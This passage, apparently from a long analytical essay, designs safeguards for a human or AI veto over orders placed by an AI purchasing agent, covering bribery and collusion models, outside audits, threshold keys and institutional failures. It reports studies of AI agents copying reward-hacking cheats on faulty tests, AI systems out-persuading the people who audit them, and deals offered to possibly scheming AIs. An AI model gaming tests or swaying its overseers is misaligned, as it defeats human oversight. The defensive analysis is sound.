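The principal might exploit this by inventing a threat to gain time while prices fall. If wrongful vetoes build up at one order in a hundred every ten days, as assumed earlier, a ten-day pause costs the supplier about $20,000 on average. The terms can limit the pause to ten days, allow only one per order, and make anyone who invents a threat pay for the delay.

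A real threat made to get rid of a strict engineer is harder to deal with. Drawing her replacement by lot helps, because whoever made the threat can't choose someone more lenient. She should also file her findings with the lawyer as she works, so that her replacement starts with the evidence that made her a target.

The engineer may falsely claim that the supplier threatened her. If she took a bribe and an investigator finds the money, that claim is her best excuse. The contract can limit the excuse to threats she reported within two days of being able to do so safely. An engineer who first mentions a threat after the recall should lose her bond and face the usual penalty.

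## Preventing collusion between the veto holder and the agent

Besides taking bribes or yielding to threats from the supplier, the engineer can collude with the side that made the promise, which includes the purchasing agent, the company it buys for (the principal) and the developer that built it. In one form of this collusion, called escape, she voids a sound order because the principal no longer wants it, and the supplier bears the loss. In the other, called silence, she lets a harmful order stand because the agent or someone responsible for it wants her to, and the principal bears the loss.

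Paying the engineer a bonus for every fault she finds would discourage silence, because she would lose money by hiding a fault. But it would make escape worse, because she could also earn the bonus by inventing faults.

### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) credits it as the first study of bribes in such a hierarchy. The agent in these models is a person, such as a manager or a contractor, who knows something the principal doesn't.

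Suppose a company wants a wall built. The job costs the builder either $70,000 or $100,000, and only he knows which. The company has to offer $100,000 to be sure he will take the job, so he makes a $30,000 profit if his cost is low. To save that money, the company hires a supervisor. Sometimes she finds proof that the cost is low, which lets the company pay only $70,000, and sometimes she finds nothing. She can hide proof that she finds, but she can't forge it.

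A low-cost builder will pay the supervisor up to $30,000 to hide what she found, and Tirole assumes that the two can make and keep such a deal. To outbid him, the company has to pay her at least $30,000 for each proof, which Kofman and Lawarrée call a bounty-hunter scheme. The company then spends $70,000 on the builder and $30,000 on the supervisor, so it saves nothing. It can recover some of the money by cutting her regular salary, though a supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay for relying on occasional bonuses. It can also make the secret worth less to the builder, for example by ordering a smaller wall whenever she finds nothing, because his hidden profit shrinks with the size of the job.

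Collusion is unprofitable when the supervisor's reward for reporting the builder's secret, plus the penalty she risks by hiding it, is at least as large as the builder's gain from keeping it hidden. Tirole found that the company loses nothing by writing contracts that make every bribe unprofitable, because it could write anything a bribe would achieve into the contracts.

This is less clear if some supervisors would refuse a bribe anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both. Suppose the buyer in the parts order paid the engineer $1 million for each correct veto, to match a $1 million bribe. The engineer correctly vetoes 4% of orders, so the bonus would cost an average of $40,000 per order. If one engineer in ten is corruptible, the bonus preserves a tenth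 of the veto's $320,000 value, or $32,000. The bonus is worth paying only if more than one engineer in eight would otherwise take the bribe.

### Two possible victims

In Tirole's model, the victim of collusion writes the contract and pays for the reward. The model fits silence fairly well, because the principal suffers from a harmful order and can decide what to pay the engineer. It fits escape badly, because the supplier is the victim and the principal, whom Tirole's contracts are meant to protect, offers the bribe. The supplier can insist on good terms before it signs, but it can't adjust them when prices fall.

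A second victim also makes it more important that nobody can forge evidence. Kofman and Lawarrée leave out cases in which a supervisor frames the agent, and remark that economists had apparently not yet studied them. A wrongful veto is much like framing, except that it harms the supplier. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* contrasts hard information, such as the result of an experiment, with soft information, such as a subjective assessment. An outdated drawing is hard information, because anyone can compare the version numbers. Whether the factory will need all the parts next year is a judgement, which an engineer hoping for a $1 million bonus can distort.

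The reward proposed earlier for proving that someone offered a bribe is safer than a bonus for vetoes, because the engineer can't earn it by cancelling an order.

### Escape and the cancellation fee

Suppose the market price of the parts falls by 15% after the supplier has paid for its tooling. Buying elsewhere would save the principal $1.5 million. The engineer would need at least $1 million to invent a fault, so she and the principal can share the remaining $0.5 million if she does.

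A cancellation fee of more than $0.5 million, paid to the supplier, removes the gain. The fee has to apply to every veto, because a fee for wrongful vetoes alone would require someone to distinguish them from rightful ones, and the principal is paying the engineer to make that difficult.

| Fee per veto | Price fall beyond which escape pays | Principal's gain from a correct veto | Most the supplier would pay to stop a correct veto |
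|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $8 million | $3 million |
| $0.5 million | 15% | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 million | 20% | $7 million | $2 million |
| $2 million | 30% | $6 million | $1 million |
| $3 million | 40% | $5 million | Nothing |

The fee makes rightful vetoes more expensive, but with $8 million at stake the principal still wants them. It would rather live with a fault that costs it less than the fee. That is usually best for the two firms together, because a veto costs the supplier $3 million, but it can harm other people. With a $3 million fee, for example, the principal would prefer to keep quiet about a fault that costs it $2 million and injures its customers. Waiving the fee for dangerous faults would encourage the principal and the engineer to invent them, so it is better to keep the fee and make the principal liable for withholding records from the engineer.

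The fee reduces what the supplier would pay to stop a veto, but if the fee is above $3 million, the supplier does better when the engineer cancels the order. With a fee above $4 million, the supplier could pay her $1 million to cancel a sound order and still make more than if the order went ahead.

All these figures assume that the principal has to pay the engineer. If the principal's agent can fool her with false stock figures instead, escape costs nothing to arrange, and the fee has to cover the whole $1.5 million. With the $1 million fee recommended earlier, the principal would then gain $0.5 million by escaping.

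A fee that follows the market would close that gap. The principal could owe the larger of $1 million and its saving from the lower price, up to $3 million. After a 15% fall it would owe $1.5 million and gain nothing by escaping, even if the engineer helped unknowingly and for free. A correct veto would be no less attractive than under the flat fee, because the principal could buy its replacement parts at the lower price. But custom parts have no published price, so the firms would have to agree on a substitute, such as an index of steel and machining costs, and a rival's private quote could still undercut it.

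### Silence and the outside auditor

An AI agent rarely has money of its own, so someone else, most likely its developer, would have to pay for the engineer's silence. Suppose the developer owes the principal $2 million whenever the engineer finds that its agent caused a harmful order. This liability gives the developer a good reason to build a careful agent. But once the agent has made a mistake, the engineer's silence is worth $2 million to the developer, twice her reservation price. If the developer owed only $0.8 million, bribing her would cost more than it saved.

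Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a model where shareholders rely on an auditor to check a manager who knows more than they do. A harsher punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The harshest possible punishment is therefore not the best one, even if auditing is free. But the punishment can't be trivial either, because auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

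Their model has two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may use the external auditor at random. The shareholders then pay for only some external audits, but a manager and an internal auditor who collude cannot be sure of avoiding one.

The engineer is in the internal auditor's position, except that she charges a fee. She already has a 20% chance of being caught, with a $5 million penalty if she is. That chance has to rise to 40% to make her refuse a $2 million bribe. If an outside firm rechecks a share *a* of the orders she lets stand, and finds every hidden fault in them, her risk is 0.2 + 0.8*a*, so *a* has to be a quarter. At $50,000 a recheck, that costs at most $12,500 per order on average. If the firm finds only half of the hidden faults, it has to recheck half of the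 orders, for up to $25,000. Both costs are small next to the $320,000 that the veto saves. Extending the $2 million reward for reporting bribes to cover the developer would also work, but the developer would have to agree to fund it.

The lawyer who picks the engineer at random can also pick at random which orders the outside firm rechecks, but only on the day the engineer reports. If she has to report by the twentieth day, the firm has ten days to find a fault while the order can still be cancelled. The three in four suppliers whose orders aren't picked can have their final answer at once.

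The assumption that outsiders never collude is weak. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, and they misreported because the plants chose and paid them. The outside firm needs the same protection as the engineer. Both firms should pay it a flat fee, and the developer should have no say in choosing it.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment in advance for not looking. The second type leaves no hidden proof for an auditor to find, since an engineer who never opens the drawings can truthfully say that she found no fault. They show that the principal can ignore this type if looking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. Comparing two drawings takes an afternoon, so it probably meets these conditions, while forecasting next year's demand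 may not. The terms can require the engineer to file her measurements and a list of the records she opened, so that the outside firm has something to check even when she reports no fault.

### Two engineers who can expose each other

If no incorruptible auditor is available, the principal can use two corruptible ones. Kofman and Lawarrée show that this works if both inspect at the same time, each finds proof that the other can't forge, and the principal rewards the one with proof and penalizes the other whenever they disagree. The developer has $2 million at stake, so it can offer each of two engineers at most $1 million. The principal can set the reward and the penalty at $1.2 million each.

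| | Second engineer reports the fault | Second engineer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer reports the fault | Both get nothing extra | First gains $1.2 million, second loses $0.2 million |
| First engineer hides it | First loses $0.2 million, second gains $1.2 million | Both gain $1 million |

Each engineer does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If her colleague reports, she avoids a loss of $0.2 million, and if her colleague hides the fault, she gets $1.2 million instead of $1 million. Both therefore report, although both would be richer if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the paper's title. The principal pays no reward when they agree, so its only regular cost is the second engineer's fee.

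This arrangement is stronger than the voting panels discussed earlier because one engineer with proof is enough. However, the engineers must not be able to talk to each other, and if the same pair works together repeatedly, they may learn to trust each other to stay silent. The arrangement also does nothing against faults that can't be proven and have to be judged.

Paying for two engineers every time may cost too much, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal can send the second one only sometimes, after the first has reported no fault. They find that this fails if the principal always tells the engineers who came first, or never does. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second engineer that she is second, and the developer doesn't know whether she has been told. An engineer who knows she is second also knows that the first one hid the fault, so she is certain she can collect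 the reward. She therefore demands a larger bribe than the developer can profitably pay after bribing the first engineer.

### An engineer who hears only from the agent

Fees, rewards and rechecks work by changing what someone gains from a corrupt deal, so they do little if the engineer believes a false account. The earlier distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which also argues that giving an agent more real authority encourages it to take initiative but means the principal loses some control. A company that uses a purchasing agent has usually accepted this loss for the sake of speed. It shouldn't also lose control of the veto by letting the agent choose and summarise what the engineer reads.

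The veto holder's professional training may not protect her from persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. In the first study, elite debaters moved opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the questions, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems also persuaded people who knew more about the question better than human persuaders did, though their lead shrank from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

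The AI systems' lead seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought the other side had made things up.

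The participants were online volunteers who discussed politics for about fifteen minutes and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. An engineer has the drawings, several weeks and a licence at risk, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The difficulty of checking dozens of claims that arrive together probably does. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that does not help when a veto expires after thirty days.

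The terms can therefore limit how the agent communicates as well as what it says. The engineer can put her questions in writing through the lawyer, as she already does to avoid blackmail. The agent can answer each one in fifty words, citing an original record for every factual claim. An AI held to the human limits was still as persuasive as a trained debater, so she should read the stock records and drawings and form her own view before she reads any explanation.

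### An AI as the veto holder

An AI veto holder can read every record, so volume is less of a problem, but it may pick up bad habits from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test and required them to report any task they could not complete.

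Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Even a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted made cheating much more common. Thirty of 68 lone agents who read it cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to look at.

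One experiment tested something close to a veto. An AI reviewer, running on the same model as the workers, read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which is encouraging for using one AI to check another's orders. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat copied it, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. An AI veto holder could therefore correctly void a faulty order and still leave an example for other purchasing agents to follow. Keeping cancelled orders out of the records those agents read is a simple precaution, but Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops others from copying it.

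The operator should also start a new session for each order and not show the veto holder a file of past approvals. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Among agents whose first problem came with an empty record, it was 32%. Past approvals may include mistakes, and correcting them later helps only partly. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

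The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

All the tasks involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody offered the agents anything. The results don't settle whether an AI holder would knowingly help an agent hide a fault. But they do show that agents imitate one another, which is enough reason not to let the holder and the purchasing agent share a workspace.

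### People who have made promises to an AI

A human holder may also owe the agent something. In June 2025 Cleo Nardo published *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which would create such obligations on purpose. A laboratory wants an AI that may not share its goals to work safely for a fixed term, in return for payment later. Since the laboratory can't contract with the AI, it signs contracts with people the AI trusts. They publicly recommend that AIs work for the laboratory, and the laboratory pays them if the AI keeps its side of the deal. Each also promises the AI to spend the money as the AI asks. No court would enforce that promise, and Nardo expects most of the scheme's credibility to come from particular people's habit of keeping promises.

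Stephen Fowler objected in the comments on the *Proposal* that it is not in humanity's interest for many prominent AI researchers to believe they are "obligated to a non-human entity". He thought the scheme would give an AI more ways to manipulate society, and that individual researchers might start bargaining with AIs on their own. Another commenter, Knight Lee, replied that if anyone needs such deals, things have already gone wrong, but agreed that the promises should mainly affect what people do in the far future, after the danger has passed.

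This is debatable as a general objection to the scheme. Lawyers and trustees owe duties to people they dislike without coming under their control, and a promise about how to spend a sum of money is a narrow duty. An AI with no credible offer from humans may also have less reason to cooperate. But for a veto holder the objection is close to decisive. Suppose the engineer will receive $1 million to spend on the agent's behalf, provided that the agent has behaved well. If she finds that it hid a faulty drawing, her veto may provide the evidence that cancels the payment. An engineer who plans to keep the money has in effect accepted a $1 million bribe for silence. One who plans to honour her promise also has a conflict of interest, and she may not recognise it because she gains nothing personally.

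Other versions reduce the conflict by dividing the work. One commenter suggested putting the money in escrow, so that the people who judge whether the AI has earned it never receive it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so that the AI would mainly have to trust the foundation. Either arrangement would keep the engineer from handling the money, as long as she is neither a judge nor a trustee.

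It is unclear whether such payments influence AIs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment that gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Anthropic's model welfare lead. A person who has given her word in such a deal may feel bound by it even if the payment doesn't influence the AI.

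The engineer should therefore declare any promises she has made to AIs, along with her income, job offers and family ties, and anyone who has made a promise to the purchasing agent should come off the list. The rule should also cover promises to other copies of the same model because, as Transformer notes, nobody has settled whether a deal with an AI is with one conversation or the whole model.

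## Keeping the veto usable when keys are lost or institutions close

Even if nobody has bribed, threatened or deceived the engineer, she may be unable to cancel the parts order if she loses her password or signing key. That depends on what carries out the veto. If the terms let her cancel by letter, a lost password delays her by an afternoon, because she can go to the lawyer's office with her passport. But if the $10 million sits in a smart contract that pays the supplier on delivery, the program accepts only a cryptographic signature, so she can't cancel without her key, even if she can prove who she is.

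### Signing keys and threshold schemes

A signing key is a long secret number. The engineer's software combines it with a message, such as an instruction to cancel the order, to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature using a public number paired with the key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, and changing one character of the message makes the signature invalid. But no office can issue a replacement if she loses the key, and anyone who copies it can sign as her.

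A threshold scheme shares this power among *n* holders, so that any *k* of them can use it together but fewer cannot. The simplest version gives each holder a complete key and has the program count signatures. Another, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a single key into shares.

To divide a key so that any two of three holders can recover it, treat the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, pick a random slope, say 3, and give the holders the line's height at 1, 2 and 3, which is 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. For a 3-of-5 scheme, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine one. (Real schemes use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a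 clock, so a share gives no hint of the key.)

Recombining the shares exposes the whole key on somebody's computer. With newer threshold signatures, the holders produce one joint signature without assembling the key. In many of these schemes, outsiders can't tell who took part, which hides individual votes from bribers.

### What the extra keys achieve

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost before the veto window closes and a 2% chance of being misused, by its holder or a thief, and that these events are independent. The veto becomes unusable when fewer than the required *k* keys remain. In a 2-of-3 scheme, this happens if exactly two keys are lost, with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or if all three are lost, with probability 0.05³. The total probability is 0.73%.

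The last two columns add a 1% chance of a single event that affects every key. The event destroys all the keys in the second-to-last column and lets somebody misuse them all in the last column.

| Scheme | Unusable | Misused | Unusable, with a shared loss | Misused, with a shared misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 2% | 5.95% | 2.98% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 15.1% | 1.00% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 1.72% | 1.12% |
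| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 1.11% | 1.01% |

If the keys are independent, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes a lockout six times less likely and misuse fifteen times less likely. When the shared events are included, the same change barely affects the risk of misuse, and about nine tenths of the remaining lockout risk comes from the one event that no number of keys protects against.

The financial losses follow the same pattern. An unusable veto costs the principal $320,000, the amount a veto saves on an average order, and a misused veto costs the supplier $3 million. With independent keys, the expected loss per order is $76,000 for one key, about $6,000 for 2-of-3 and about $600 for 3-of-5. With both shared events, it is about $39,000 for 2-of-3 and about $34,000 for 3-of-5, more than fifty times the 3-of-5 loss with independent keys.

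Making the keys less alike is therefore better than adding more. Halving both shared risks under 2-of-3 saves about $17,000 per order, while adding two more keys saves about $5,000. A shared event could be a faulty update to three devices of the same make, a fire at the one office where three colleagues keep their keys, or the collapse of the firm that employs them all. The holders should have different employers and devices, and preferably live in different cities.

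The other two holders don't have to be engineers, because they can confirm that the veto comes from her and leave the technical judgement to her. But in a 2-of-3 scheme they could also cancel the order without her, so they need the same protection against bribery as she does.

### The cryptographers' lost election

In the autumn of 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, held an online election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the system required all three parts. This was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes, according to the association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

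One of the trustees, Moti Yung, lost his key for good. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR voided the election and immediately began another, due to run until 20 December, according to CyberMaterial's *Cryptographers Void Election After Key Loss*. Yung resigned as a trustee.

heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. With the illustrative odds, a 3-of-3 scheme is nearly three times as likely to become unusable as a single key. The IACR switched to 2-of-3 and promised a clear procedure for looking after keys.

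A reader of Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether any two trustees could now collude, and another replied that they could and recommended requiring three of five. That criticism is correct, but under the earlier rule, which required all three trustees, any one of them could block the result by losing a key or falsely claiming to have lost one. The IACR called Yung's loss an honest mistake, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an engineer who took a bribe to stay silent could give the same explanation. As with threats, the terms should set a deadline for reporting a lost key, such as one day.

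The association could take another month and repeat its election, but a veto holder who discovers a lost key on the last day of the window may not get another chance to veto.

### Drift's missing delay

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, made the opposite choice and let any two of the five people on its Security Council change who controlled the exchange. With the illustrative odds, a 2-of-5 scheme becomes unusable in 0.003% of cases, but someone can misuse it in 0.38%, about three times the figure for 2-of-3.

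On 1 April 2026, thieves used two members' approvals to take control of the Drift exchange and drained it in about 12 minutes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) put the loss at about $285 million, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put it at $295 million. The two members did not know what they were approving. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the thieves had posed as a trading firm since the previous autumn, meeting Drift's staff at conferences, helping to fix minor problems and depositing more than $1 million of their own money. Drift attributes the operation to a group linked to North Korea.

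Crowell & Moring, a law firm, recommends requiring a majority for decisions like this, such as three of five. The thieves would then have had to deceive a third member. This would help, but probably less than the table suggests, because its first columns assume that members make mistakes independently. People who have spent six months befriending an organisation may be able to fool a third member in the same way as the first two.

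A delay would have been a better protection. BlockSec points out that the approvals didn't expire and the transfer of control took effect immediately, so the thieves could choose when to act and nobody had time to intervene. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm quoted by The Hacker News (2026), says that a change to the council with no delay removed the exchange's "last line of defense". If the transfer had been delayed by 48 hours, the other three members could have stopped it, provided they were watching and the rules allowed them to cancel it.

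A separate service for moving funds between blockchains did hold two of the thieves' transfers until late July. One was for 558 ether, worth about $1.25 million at the prices Drift was using.

The council was meant to protect users' deposits, most of which are still missing. The exchange has reopened as Velocity, with delays on sensitive actions. In October 2026, it began giving victims a recovery token for each dollar they had lost. The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026) reported that a token could be exchanged for about one cent, though holders could wait in the hope of getting more. The authorities and other companies had frozen about $9.2 million of the stolen funds.

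The three-day delay proposed earlier for coerced vetoes also helps if somebody tricks the engineer into signing one. The delay works only if both firms receive an alert as soon as she signs. Her signature should also name the order and expire within a day or so, so that nobody can save it until prices fall. The terms should treat the veto as made on the day she files it, because otherwise the delay would shorten a 30-day window to 27 days.

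### Bodies without enough members

A quorum, the minimum number of members a body needs to act, works like a threshold scheme for people. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats, and three members decide each case. If each seat had an independent 5% chance of being empty, the chance that the body could not act would be about six in a million.

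All the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body could go vacant for the same reason, because WTO members appoint its judges by consensus and any one country can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers, and the judges' terms ran out one by one. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020.

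A country that loses a WTO case can delay the ruling indefinitely by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members. A panel's ruling normally becomes binding unless every WTO member rejects it, but an appeal suspends it until the Appellate Body decides. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, eight days after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. Governments have filed more than two dozen such appeals. The trade commitments remain in force, and countries still keep many of them, but a complainant can no longer count on a final ruling.

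In 2020 the European Union, China and several other members of the World Trade Organization created a substitute for its Appellate Body, using arbitrators to hear appeals. It covers only disputes between governments that have joined, and the United States has not. Replacing a veto holder after a dispute has begun would be similarly difficult, since whichever firm benefits from the vacancy has no reason to agree to a replacement.

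Every step in the parts contract that waits for somebody to act has the same weakness. If the second engineer has to review a veto before it takes effect, and there is no second engineer, the supplier can stop any veto by asking for a review. Each of these steps needs a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody meets it. For a review, the simplest rule is that the veto stands unless the reviewer reverses it within the three days.

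The United States' Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's surveillance programmes, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members, leaving one. A judge ruled that May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board has no veto even when all its seats are filled, so it resembles a veto holder only loosely. But the European Commission relied on it in 2023, when it allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to certified American firms and described the board's oversight as one of the safeguards.

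The data kept flowing after the board lost its quorum. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a French politician's challenge to the arrangement, but it judged the safeguards as they stood in 2023, so it did not take the later dismissals into account. He appealed in October. The European arrangement continued without one of its safeguards, whereas contested WTO rulings stopped taking effect. The parts contract could fail in either way, depending on whether the holder's silence makes it binding or lets it lapse.

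More seats would not have kept either body working, because one government could stop appointments or dismiss members. The president also runs the agencies that the privacy board oversees, and the United States is often a party to WTO disputes. In the parts contract, neither firm should be able to dismiss the engineer on its own or block her replacement by withholding consent. Once both firms have approved the list, they should have no further say.

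### When a company with obligations is sold

A company that holds the veto can go bankrupt, and someone else may buy what remains of it. The sale of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is a current test of whether a company's promises pass to the buyer. Character.AI held no veto, but it had made promises about its users' private conversations. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

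Character.AI's privacy promises were inconsistent from the start. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) contrasts a notice on the company's website, which said it did not sell personal information for money, with a privacy policy that let it disclose information when selling its assets. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports a court filing in which the chatbot goes further than either, assuring a user that it won't share anything "unless you give the okay". A chatbot can't control who buys the company, so this was an empty commitment of the kind described earlier.

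In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract, so any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to follow the privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. They also objected to the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and the contract did not name its parent company or investors.

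The court did order the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, a temporary guardian who would advise on the sale. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) notes, however, that the judge chose the company's narrower description of the job over the one the states wanted.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid worth over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep the service running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chat histories will move with the platform. The buyer says it is committed to the existing privacy standards, but whether anyone can enforce that commitment depends on the final terms. The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

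So far, the clearest protection is the one the states demanded for under-18s. Character.AI's safety measures are less secure. In 2025 it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse voluntary restrictions (Alaska Native News, *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer can also accept stricter terms than the old owner had. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the winning bidders agreed to new limits on their use of its data (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data*, 2025).

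When a firm that holds a veto is sold, the main danger is who buys it. A small inspection firm might sell for less than the supplier would lose from a correct veto, so the supplier could buy the firm and control the veto without bribing anyone. To prevent this, the firm's role should end when its ownership changes, unless both the principal and the supplier approve the new owner.

A clause that ends the role upon bankruptcy is less reliable, since American courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that end a contract merely because one side is insolvent. A bankrupt firm can also abandon its unfinished contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that may be worth little. It is safer to base the transfer on the holder's conduct, such as a missed report or a lapsed licence, and to have the successor sign its own contract before the order begins.

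### Successors, signs of life and recovery keys

A successor who has already agreed to serve can take over within days, and the list of engineers for the parts order provides one. The lawyer who draws from the list also needs a named replacement, in case their practice closes. If no one on the list is available, an outside body such as an engineering institute can appoint someone, as institutions already do in commercial arbitration when the parties can't agree on an arbitrator.

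Naming successors gives people a reason to remove a strict engineer, even if they can't choose who replaces her. The transfer is also risky. When Drift replaced a council member on 27 March 2026, the change cancelled the approvals the thieves had collected, but within three days they had enough again. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped them, because people expect unusual signature requests during a handover. The old engineer's unused approvals should therefore lapse when the new one takes over, and the new one should confirm every signature request by telephone during the first week.

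Somebody also has to notice if the engineer is gone. Her weekly report, which already carries the duress code, can also show that she is still available. If she misses one, the lawyer can remind her and give her three days to answer before drawing a successor. If she disappeared just after sending a report, she would then be replaced within ten days.

A reminder can prevent most mistaken transfers. Suppose an honest engineer who can still do the job misses 2% of her reports because of illness or a broken laptop. Over four weeks, she has a 7.8% chance of missing at least one, which is higher than the 5% chance that she loses her key. Without a reminder, most transfers would therefore be mistaken. If she answers nine reminders in ten, the chance of a mistaken transfer falls to 0.8%.

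An attacker can try to produce the same silence by blocking her email or stealing her phone, so the lawyer should try to reach her in at least two ways, one of which does not depend on her devices. An attacker can also try to keep the reports coming after she has gone. A signature proves only that somebody has the key, and a program that has it can sign a report every Monday. The lawyer can therefore ask her for something a stored program is less likely to manage, such as a short video call about what she checked that week. Because video can be faked convincingly, the lawyer should also meet her once before the order begins.

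A recovery key solves the simpler problem, where the engineer is present but can't sign. Keeping a full copy of her key in a bank safe makes the veto much harder to lose but almost doubles the chance of misuse. A better recovery key can only replace her key with a new one, after a seven-day wait during which she can block the change with the old key. The table uses the same 5% and 2% for each key and assumes she notices nine in ten attempts to replace hers.

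| Arrangement | Unusable | Misused |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 2% |
| One key and a full copy | 0.25% | 4% |
| One key and a recovery key with a seven-day wait | 0.25% if the window pauses, up to 1.4% if it does not | 2.2% |

The higher figure in the last row covers an engineer who loses her key in the final week, when a replacement would arrive too late. Pausing the window for recovery solves this, within the ten-day limit that already applies to threats. During the wait, however, a thief who has stolen her key can use it to block the replacement. In that case the lawyer should be able to freeze the old key after checking the engineer's identity in person, but not to sign with either key.

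The contract needs a final rule for when the ten days run out and nobody can take up the veto. Simply letting the order stand, or simply cancelling it, would reward the firm that benefits for getting rid of every engineer. A compromise is to let the order stand but allow the principal to cancel it within another week by paying the supplier's full $3 million loss. The principal could then avoid a recall, but would gain little by cancelling just because prices had fallen. It would still have to find the fault without the engineer's help, so it should receive whatever findings she had filed before she disappeared.

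## Settling whether the conditions for a veto were met

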